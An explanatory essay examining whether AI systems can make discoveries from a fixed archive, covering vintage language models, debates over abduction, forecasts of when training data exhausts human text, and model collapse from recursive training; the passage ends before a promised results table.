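The first two are plausible, and even Yudkowsky's critics tend to grant them. The other two cause the trouble.

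### Counting bits

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely theories therefore takes at least ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. By this measure, a few frames of video contain far more information than a physicist needs.

But an observation separates two theories only if they disagree about it. For theories A and B and independent observations d₁, d₂ and so on, the rule is

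log₂ [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log₂ [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log₂ [P(dᵢ | A) / P(dᵢ | B)]

The first term on the right is the reasoner's preference before seeing any data. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner prefers simple theories, so each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. If A takes 20 more bits than B, the odds against A start at about a million to one. Twenty observations that are each twice as likely under A as under B would make the odds even, but observations that are equally likely under both wouldn't change the odds, even if there were a million of them.

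The computational physicist who blogs as titotal agrees that an AI would learn a great deal from the webcam's first few frames. It might work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that they speed up as they fall. After that, each frame mostly repeats what the previous ones showed.

Many theories predict the same fall. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen planet about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A reasoner who prefers simple theories should count that against it. Two apples falling side by side would even look like evidence against Newton, because their attraction is too weak to see. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is less than three trillionths of a newton. Each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten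 seconds. (titotal gives a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder than the apples attract each other. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction between two balls only because he built an apparatus for it, with a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

General relativity would be even harder to find, because its predictions differ from Newton's by tiny amounts, which astronomers detected in Mercury's orbit and in starlight passing close to the sun. titotal also admits that the critique's pictures of an apple and of grass were generated by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

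Yudkowsky might reply that he only claimed the reasoner would consider general relativity, whereas titotal took him to mean that it would find the theory reasonably likely. The weaker claim is true, but almost trivially. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal procedure that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones, so it gives general relativity some probability before the first frame arrives. Having the theory on a list of countless hypotheses does not help the reasoner build anything.

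### Computing power and missing facts

Solomonoff induction also requires unlimited computing power, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A theory that takes 300 bits to write down has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ alternatives of the same length, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical machine could test them one by one, so a real reasoner needs a way to find good theories without listing them all.

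Working out what a theory implies can take just as many resources. The equations of quantum mechanics cover nearly all of chemistry in principle, but no existing computer can solve them exactly for a large molecule. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them in the laboratory. An AI system without a laboratory would have the same equations and face the same difficulty, though faster computers and better approximations would help.

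Some facts are not in the record. Yudkowsky notes that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Perfect independence may be rare, but a correlation can be too weak to use, like the one between old polls and the exact vote count in a later election.

The record also keeps growing for the people in Yudkowsky's story. New grids arrive, and the third forces a major revision of the physics they had inferred from the first two. Millennia later, their knowledge of that physics is still incomplete. They then get into the aliens' computer network, read a few of the aliens' physics papers, and send instructions to the aliens' laboratories. The best-known story about how little data a superintelligence needs therefore still has the superintelligence read the literature and use the experiments of the civilisation it came from.

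None of this shows that a real AI system would soon run out of things to discover. A library contains much more information than a webcam provides, including the results of Cavendish's experiment, centuries of astronomy and many failed theories. titotal is right that physics needs observations made for the purpose, but scientists have already made many of them.

### The 1911 test

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing what a system can discover from a fixed record by training it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence. He set a similar standard in an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, where he also asked whether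 a system that plays Go superbly could have invented the game.

The cutoff date is necessary because an ordinary language model has read about general relativity thousands of times. If it derives the theory correctly, nobody can tell whether it reasoned or remembered. One way to avoid this problem is to change the physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three leading models everyday descriptions of events in worlds with unfamiliar laws. Each model had to infer the rules, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and then check its own work for errors. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force is proportional to velocity (F = mv), and 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics. They passed none of 15 in "Decay World", with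 invented laws in four areas of physics.

In Decay World the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they slipped back into the equations of real physics. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reviewed its work and reported no mistakes. These errors suggest that a record can hinder reasoning as well as supply material for it. Fifteen runs per world is a small sample, though, and developers have since released stronger models.

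### A model from 1930

The other way to prevent recall is to restrict what the model is trained on, as Hassabis suggested. This requires a vintage model. The largest one described in detail so far is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *Introducing talkie* also mentions several similar projects, among them Machina Mirabilis.

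They first calculated how many bits per byte the model needed to predict each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. This measure of surprise is closely related to perplexity. Surprise rose after 1930, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A description may be surprising because it contains new words, even if the event itself was foreseeable, and the training data accidentally included some later text, as described below. The results therefore don't establish that Talkie could predict events a decade or two ahead.

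A second test asked whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of models, one vintage and one modern, a standard set of Python programming problems. The prompts included a few example programs, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse, although larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. All their correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best one, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. This was a real inference about inverse operations, but a very short one, and people had supplied the rest of the code.

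The third comparison used a "modern twin", a model with the same design as Talkie that Levine and colleagues trained on web text with the same amount of computing. The twin scored higher on average. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so these abilities don't seem to depend on recent text. The researchers suspect the rest of the gap comes from poor scans and from the different subjects people wrote about before 1931.

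The scans are a serious handicap because optical character recognition software had to convert every page from an image into text. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it tends to insert modern facts into the old texts.

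### What vintage models can prove

If Talkie fails to derive general relativity, the cause may be the model rather than the record. A modern model of the same size is also poor at theoretical physics, even with all of today's physics in its training data. Talkie has the added problem of garbled training text, which is especially harmful in equations because a single wrong symbol can ruin them. A fair test would therefore compare a vintage model with a modern one of equal ability, on problems that neither has seen solved. If the most capable vintage model is far behind the best modern models, its failures are weak evidence of what the modern models could do with an equally old archive.

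To narrow this gap, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, the project's page (talkie-lm) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still listed only 13-billion-parameter models. The researchers also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be a much better test, though still far less capable than the systems people now use for research.

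Success would also be hard to interpret, because text from after the cutoff leaks into the training data through wrongly dated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. An earlier Talkie with 7 billion parameters clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This leakage may also partly explain why events of the 1930s and 1940s were less surprising to it than later ones.

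Leaked text from after a model's cutoff date matters more for a claimed discovery than for a general test score. If a model is supposed to have seen only text up to 1911, a few later pages hardly change its average performance on arithmetic, but one footnote about starlight bending around the sun could reveal what to look for. Before crediting such a model with a discovery, researchers would have to search the training data for traces of the answer and test the model for other information about later years.

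Modern influence also enters after pretraining. To turn Talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first trained it on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the model's answers, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes the model less authentic, and the 7-billion-parameter version talked in listicles afterward. They hope vintage models will eventually be able to judge one another. The base model has had none of this later training, so it is the safer choice for tests of discovery.

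### Whether language models can find new axioms

Some researchers expect even a very large vintage model to fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack one of the kinds of reasoning that Einstein needed. Zahavy uses a classification from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to derive the result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot make the "jump" to a new axiom.

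He argues against induction on the grounds that Einstein had no errors to learn from. Newton's theory was very accurate. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, seemed easy to explain by an undiscovered planet, which astronomers had already named Vulcan. A system that only looked for better ways to fit the data would have had almost nothing to improve, and might have settled for Vulcan.

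Deduction does not help a system find new axioms, because it starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, perhaps faster than Einstein did. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields. The mistake took two more years to correct. A program that systematically tried dropping assumptions might have found it sooner.

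Zahavy thinks a model could not have produced the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein reached it in 1907 by imagining that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. In Zahavy's view, this depended on a physical sense of what falling is like. He proposes giving AI systems world models, simulators in which they can act and see what happens, for example by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

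A 1911 cutoff is too late to test Zahavy's claim, because Einstein had already included the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article. A complete archive from 1911 would therefore contain the jump, and by Zahavy's own account, a model with that archive might go on to derive general relativity. Researchers testing his claim would need a cutoff before 1907 and training data that included Einstein's 1905 papers.

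Zahavy is right that deduction cannot supply its own premises, but a language model can also propose new premises by sampling. The practical difficulty is knowing which ones deserve years of work. Zahavy's description, "structurally incapable", is much stronger than his evidence supports, since he examines one historical case and runs no experiment. The mathematical discoveries AI systems made later in 2026 don't refute him, because they concern problems people had already posed within accepted axioms.

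Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, accept that language models cannot make the jump but reject Zahavy's reason. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. He did not get this idea from bodily experience. They say he gave up an old assumption because classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. They also cite two replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum field theory. Farmer argues that one kind of abduction, recognising that two separate structures are the same, needs no body.

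Balani and Panda suggest that what matters is the cost of being wrong. In their proposal, a system can produce a truly new axiom only if its physical costs rise with its error, or

∂E_cost / ∂ε > 0

where ε is the size of the error and E_cost the energy the system spends. A language model with fixed weights doesn't meet this condition, since a false sentence takes no more electricity to produce than a true one. They cite an experiment in which a model with 70 billion parameters went from 100% accuracy on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its choice of words barely changed.

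The experiment usefully shows that a model can be badly wrong without any sign of it in its output probabilities, but it doesn't show that the remedy has to be energy. A program that fails its tests can send a system back to try again, even though the failed version used no extra electricity. Balani and Panda say that they have not tested their criterion. Their account of Planck also weakens their argument a little, because they write that he had no dataset to compress but also that he already had a formula that fitted the existing measurements.

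Zahavy wants simulators, and Balani and Panda want different hardware, but neither paper claims that the missing ingredient has to come from living people. If they are right, a language model confined to an archive could only work out the consequences of existing ideas, but an AI system with other equipment might escape that limit without human help. A simulator is only a partial substitute for the world, though, because it obeys whatever laws its makers put in, as titotal's fake apple shows.

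### Discoveries from rare examples

More modest discoveries are easier to test. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied how a model's ability to produce unseen truths depends on the examples it learned from. They concentrated on "monofacts", facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If there are N training examples, the monofact rate is

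μ̂ = (number of facts that occur exactly once) / N

A statistical rule named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how much remains unseen from the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. If 300 of the first 1,000 birds a visitor spots in a forest belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 30%.

Earlier work had used the same rule to explain why language models make things up. A model that has learned that many facts are rare will assign some probability to statements it has never seen, and most such statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that some unseen statements are plausible and that discoveries have to come from among them. Leaving out a small sampling term, the probability that the model gives to discoveries is at most

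β(μ̂ + calibration error)

Here β is the highest chance that any one of these plausible statements has of being true, and calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies. More monofacts leave more room for both discoveries and errors. If half of the plausible candidates are true, the model will, on average, make one false suggestion from among them for each discovery.

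To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials from a public database as it stood in November 2024. The models then had to name materials that first appeared in the database's September 2025 version. A monofact here was an example whose combination of chemical elements occurred only once in the training set. The researchers varied the share of monofacts from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. Within 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new materials when trained on no monofacts and 27.8% when trained only on monofacts.

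The increase held for both models and in a second task, predicting which small change to a stretch of DNA would alter its activity in a specified way. Discoveries still rose when every training set contained the same number of element combinations, so variety alone did not explain the increase. Training on the same examples three or five times eliminated the effect. Rare examples from one science did not replace those from another, since models trained only on the DNA task found few new materials, however many monofacts their training data contained.

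The models had not seen these truths, so a fixed record can yield more than people have explicitly put into it. But the models were given the elements, the desired properties and the geometry of the crystal they had to name, with only its composition removed. The researchers also knew the answers. A chemist who had 16 suggestions but didn't know the answer would have to find out which, if any, was right, and that might require new measurements. Naming a material from such clues is also much easier than thinking of the equivalence principle.

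If a developer has only a fixed archive, its rare items may be the most valuable to keep, because they can be used to build a better training set without any new writing. Repeating familiar material enlarges the archive and lowers the monofact rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once), but it doesn't add to what a model can discover.

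## The limited stock of human text and the supply of new text

Developers have improved language models partly by training each generation on more text, but the supply of human writing is limited. If training sets keep growing, they will eventually include nearly all the public text worth using. After that, developers who want more human writing will have to wait for people to produce it.

### Estimating the stock

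Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to forecast when training sets would exhaust the stock of human text. They compared the size of the largest training sets, which had reached about 2 trillion distinct words and were doubling roughly every 16 months, with five estimates of the stock. One estimate used the size of the Common Crawl web archive, and another multiplied the number of internet users by the amount each one writes. The median estimates ranged from about 100 trillion words for Common Crawl to more than a thousand times that for a method based on recorded speech. But developers preferred books, news, scientific papers and carefully chosen web pages. Villalobos and colleagues put this high-quality stock at only 9 trillion words and expected developers to exhaust it before 2026.

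Developers passed that limit early. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised *Will we run out of data?* and gave two reasons why their first estimate had been too low. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of the high-quality stock about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that a model could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

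The effective stock is the public text good enough to train on, with an allowance for repetition. Villalobos and colleagues now put it at around 400 trillion tokens, though their own summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. To project the size of training sets, they combined past growth of about 2.4-fold a year with a calculation from computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a fixed computing budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens should therefore have D/20 parameters and take C = 6D²/20 operations, so

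D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which is the whole effective stock. The median forecast for reaching that point is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

Many developers train a smaller model on more text than this formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Using five times as many tokens per parameter with the same computing budget takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, so this practice brings the forecast date forward by about a year.

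By the same arithmetic, a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only about 2.6 years if training sets keep growing at that rate, so even this vague estimate of the stock gives a fairly narrow range of dates.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the forecast, estimates that language models' training sets have grown 3.7-fold a year over the longer run. Its table of training-set sizes lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, 2.4 times the figure for Llama 3 a year earlier. Continued growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought training sets to about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026.

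The training sets that developers disclosed in 2026 were much smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of Chinese open models, gives 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used 28.5 trillion, up from 23 trillion for an earlier model, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training an existing model on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and other media. That model's earlier training had used about 16 trillion, which brings the total to roughly 31 trillion. Each of these developers used more data than before, but none passed Qwen3.

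This could mean that good text is getting scarce, or that developers found better uses for their money, such as more post-training. The figures come mostly from companies that publish their models' weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have trained on much more text. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day, so the larger figure may have been estimated from computing power. Training totals can also include repeated text and text written by other models, so they are an imperfect measure of how much of the stock of human text a developer has used.

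### How much new writing adds

The stock grows slowly. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that text of all kinds grows by about 7% a year and high-quality text by 4 to 5%. Suppose the effective stock is 400 trillion tokens in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, while the largest training set starts at DeepSeek's 33 trillion and grows 2.4-fold a year. The figures below are in trillions of tokens.

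| Year | Training set | Effective stock | Text added to the training set over the next year | New human text over the next year | New human text as a share of what is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 400 | 46 | 20 | 43% |
| 2027 | 79 | 420 | 111 | 21 | 19% |
| 2028 | 190 | 441 | 266 | 22 | 8% |
| 2029 | 456 | 463 | 639 | 23 | 4% |

Training sets become as large as the stock of human text after about three years. If people stopped writing altogether in 2026, this would happen only about two months sooner. By 2028, new human writing could meet only a small part of the demand for more training text.

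Once the stock is used up, a developer who insists on human text can expand the training set only with newly written text, which adds just 5% a year. By the formula above, that supports about 10% more computing a year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold at about 2.5-fold a year. Developers are unlikely to leave so much computing power idle, so they have a strong reason to find other training data.

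Volume is a poor measure of what new writing contributes, however. Discoveries and decisions made in 2027 can appear only in text from 2027 or later. The first papers on a new disease would add almost nothing to the volume of a 400-trillion-token archive, but a model trained without them would have no information about the disease. An AI developer might therefore stop needing most new human writing but still depend heavily on a small part of it.

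### Ways to stretch a fixed stock

The easiest way to get more from the same text is to repeat it during training, and the revised forecast already accounts for this. Training runs typically go through their data one to four times, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Whether repetition helps depends on what the developer wants from the text. It kept models trained on the Pile close to the latest version of Wikipedia, but in experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues it cancelled the benefit of rare examples.

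Another option is to learn more from each token. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes choosing the Muon training method for this purpose and adding synthetic data to get more out of the available high-quality text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on less than half as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Only part of this reduction comes from using data better, and nobody knows exactly how much. Villalobos and colleagues also considered methods for selecting the most useful text but found the gains modest.

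A developer can also keep the same text and make the model larger. Using a simple calculation, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this can give gains equivalent to up to about 100 times more computing power before progress levels off. A larger model can learn the existing text more thoroughly, but extra parameters don't fix the errors that come from having too few examples.

Images and video offer less training data than their bulk suggests. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. Their 2022 estimate of 8 trillion to 23 trillion images online would equal roughly 240 trillion to 690 trillion tokens, about as much as the effective stock of text. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays its exhaustion by less than ten months. Scientific instruments produce far more data. A 2015 forecast expected between 2 million and 40 million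 terabytes of genetic data a year by 2025. It's unclear how much a language model would learn from DNA sequences, but they are measurements of nature, so a system that could learn from them would need less human writing.

Private text is another large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Adding both to the public web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also seriously violate people's privacy, and rival companies control different parts of it. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues suggested that a worldwide effort to record every text message, phone call and video meeting might yield 10¹⁶ words. Even if all of it were good enough to train on, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would use it up about four years after the present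 stock ran out.

Developers also could not pay people to write enough. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is still less than the increase in training-set size between 2027 and 2028 in the example above. Paying a few thousand specialists to write about things the archive lacks would cost far less, but it would fill gaps in content without adding much text.

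The remaining source is text written by AI models, which can damage later models if developers use it carelessly. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage through some mix of synthetic data, other media and more efficient learning. They treat 2028 as the date when one source runs out, and state that they are not predicting progress will stop then.

### What AI use does to the supply

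All these calculations assume that people keep writing at roughly the usual rate. AI may change that, because people can now ask a chatbot things they used to ask one another in public, and a question to a chatbot leaves nothing on the public web. When someone posts a question on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, the answers stay online for other people and for future training sets. Readers also vote on the answers, and the votes record human judgement.

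The information isn't always lost. The programmer may tell the chatbot that its first suggestion failed and paste in the error message, and the company that runs the chatbot may be able to train on that conversation. Some of the information then goes into private records that only that company can use, instead of a public archive. But the answer that another programmer would have worked out and posted is still lost. In Le's model of people who ask an AI system instead of finding things out, this loss eventually makes the system less accurate.

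People are also using AI more in the writing they still publish. Epoch AI found that authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of them, authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors acknowledged using a language model in 17% of biology preprints. These counts could mislead in either direction, because some authors may use AI without mentioning it, while others may acknowledge it for correcting their grammar. They also don't measure how much of the text AI wrote. A proof that a mathematician found with AI may be more useful for training a later model than one found without it.

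The share of AI writing on the web as a whole is harder to estimate. The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation* asserts that a new web article is now more likely to come from AI than from a person, but gives no figures. AI models produce enough text for this to be possible. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than twice the yearly growth of the effective human stock in the example above. Most of those words went to individual users and never reached the public web. Even a modest share of AI text makes it harder for developers to collect new human writing, because they must tell the two apart.

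### Who may use the new text

AI developers can lose access to new text even if people keep writing it. A website's owner can ask the operators of crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit the site. If they ignore the request, the owner can try to block the crawlers or put the pages behind a login or a paywall. These measures restrict access to new text more than to existing text, because archives such as Common Crawl keep the copies they have already made, and publishers cannot easily recall them.

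The loss of volume would not change the forecast much. If half the effective stock became unavailable, training sets would reach the limit less than ten months sooner. Losing new content could matter more, particularly if the best sources of current facts closed first.

Developers can pay for access to human writing. In 2024, The Star's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* reported that companies including OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. That year, Villalobos and colleagues noted that leading AI laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Payment could also encourage people to keep producing writing that free chatbot answers might otherwise make unprofitable. A developer that pays for news or research depends on the people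 who produce it, much as a newspaper depends on its reporters.

### Less variety

AI use could make human writing less varied even if the amount of it stays the same. The best-known recent experiment on variety involved only machines. In January 2026, as The News Minute describes, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected a program that turns text into images to one that describes images in words, and let each work from the other's output. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. It ended with a bland formal room with nobody in it. Other runs also drifted towards a few stock scenes, such as city skylines and grand buildings, whatever the starting text.

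Some of this loss would happen with people too, since a caption always leaves out part of a picture. Nobody chose or corrected the images during the experiment, so it is evidence of what happens to AI output without people, but it can't show that people who use AI produce less varied work.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* cites experiments in which people who used generative AI produced more similar work. The experiments measured effects after a single use. To explore what might happen over many generations, the paper adds AI to Henrich's model of skill, with its copying loss α and spread β. It distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work.

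Both uses reduce α and β. In one simulation, complementary use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both. Take a skill for which α is seven times β, with 1,000 learners. Measured in units of the original β, Henrich's formula then gives:

| AI use | How far the average learner falls short of the person copied | Growth in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 0.5 |
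| Complement | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Substitute | 3.2 | 0.2 |

People who let AI do their work get the best results at first, but a population where everyone does this improves most slowly, because it has fewer exceptional results to copy. In the simulation, the group that started by substituting AI for its own work led for the first 18 generations and then fell behind. When everyone could learn from everyone else, substitution still took over, since people copied whoever was doing better at the time. Using AI to complement one's own work could win out only if people learned mostly within separate groups, so that a group with more variety had time to pull ahead. In one set of runs, this required more than 90% of learning to happen within the group.

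These results follow from numbers the researchers chose, and *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* acknowledges that the model lacks strong empirical support. Henrich's original model is also disputed. The paper leaves out the possibility that AI lets people copy and improve skills much faster, which could outweigh a smaller gain in each cycle. Even with substitution, skill keeps growing in this example, so human culture still produces new things for AI systems to learn from, only more slowly than it would without them.

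## What happens when models are trained on their own output

A model can write as much text as its developer will pay for, so its output is an obvious substitute for scarce human writing. Some developers train on such text deliberately, while others do so by accident because their crawlers pick it up from the web. Copying a model's weights loses nothing, but a new model trained on an old one's text learns only from a sample of what the old one could produce, and may never learn what the sample happens to leave out. These losses can add up if each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output.

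### What counts as collapse

Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety when developers train successive generations of models on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare things. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and often hardly varies. They name three sources of error:

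- Statistical error arises because any finite sample leaves something out.
- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data exactly, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks.
- Approximation error arises when the training procedure fails to find the best available model, even with unlimited data.

Each generation of models passes its errors on to the next, which usually adds its own. Shumailov and colleagues identify three types of error and consider statistical error the most important.

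Researchers define collapse differently, which partly explains why they disagree about how dangerous it is. The proofs in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) count only errors that grow without limit. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) takes the word literally and examines whether models become useless. It also mentions a 2024 paper by Dohmatob and colleagues that uses "collapse" when models gain less from additional data than they would if all the data were real, meaning that they came from the original source and not from a model. A model that gets slightly worse and then levels off might therefore have collapsed by Dohmatob and colleagues' definition but not by the one in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*.

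### The simplest case

Suppose the "model" is just a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean μ and a variance σ². Someone draws M values from the true curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. They then draw M values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit another curve, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

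σ̂² = (1/M) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the sample. On average, this estimate is slightly too small, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)²

The expected values of the two terms on the right are Mσ² and σ², so the expected estimate is (1 − 1/M)σ². The same shrinkage happens in every round, and after t rounds

E[σ̂ₜ²] = (1 − 1/M)ᵗ σ²

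With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds. A few runs with much more variance left raise this average, and the median run has only about 13% left. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the variance.

Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead of M, which corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves only 96% of the original. Such fluctuations shrink the variance in nearly every run, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average at σ². With 100 samples, the median run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 rounds. By then, the mean is typically off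 by about one original standard deviation.

Individual facts or words can disappear altogether. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the next model matches the sample's proportions exactly, it gives the missing item a probability of zero, and no later sample can contain it. As this repeats, eventually only one item remains. Each item's chance of being the last one equals its original share, so common items are more likely to remain than rare ones.

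A real language model is less strict than this, because it assigns some probability even to statements that weren't in its training data. A lost fact could in principle reappear, but the model's probabilities wouldn't distinguish it from equally improbable falsehoods.

All of these calculations assume that each generation learns only from the output of the previous one. (A misprint in the original article gave a different assumption, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) put right in an *Author Correction*.)

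### Replacing the original data

Shumailov and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in language models, using OPT-125m, a small 125-million-parameter model from Meta. Further training on a collection of Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue each 64-token block of that text with 64 new tokens, trained the next generation on the results, and repeated the process for nine generations. Perplexity ended up 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

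*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* illustrates the decline with successive models' continuations of a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote some muddled sentences about Revival architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repeated phrases made the models perform worse, because they produced poorer continuations to avoid repetition, and perplexity doubled compared with the original setup.

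Part of the damage probably came from generating text with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and so tends to avoid unusual wording. This removes rare material faster than ordinary random sampling would.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They trained small language models, of 9 million to 126 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each later round they trained a new model from scratch, either on the previous model's output alone or on that output added to everything used before. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks improbable tokens. The table shows their results for the smallest model, converted to perplexity on the original kind of story. Its perplexity was 6.2 after the first round.

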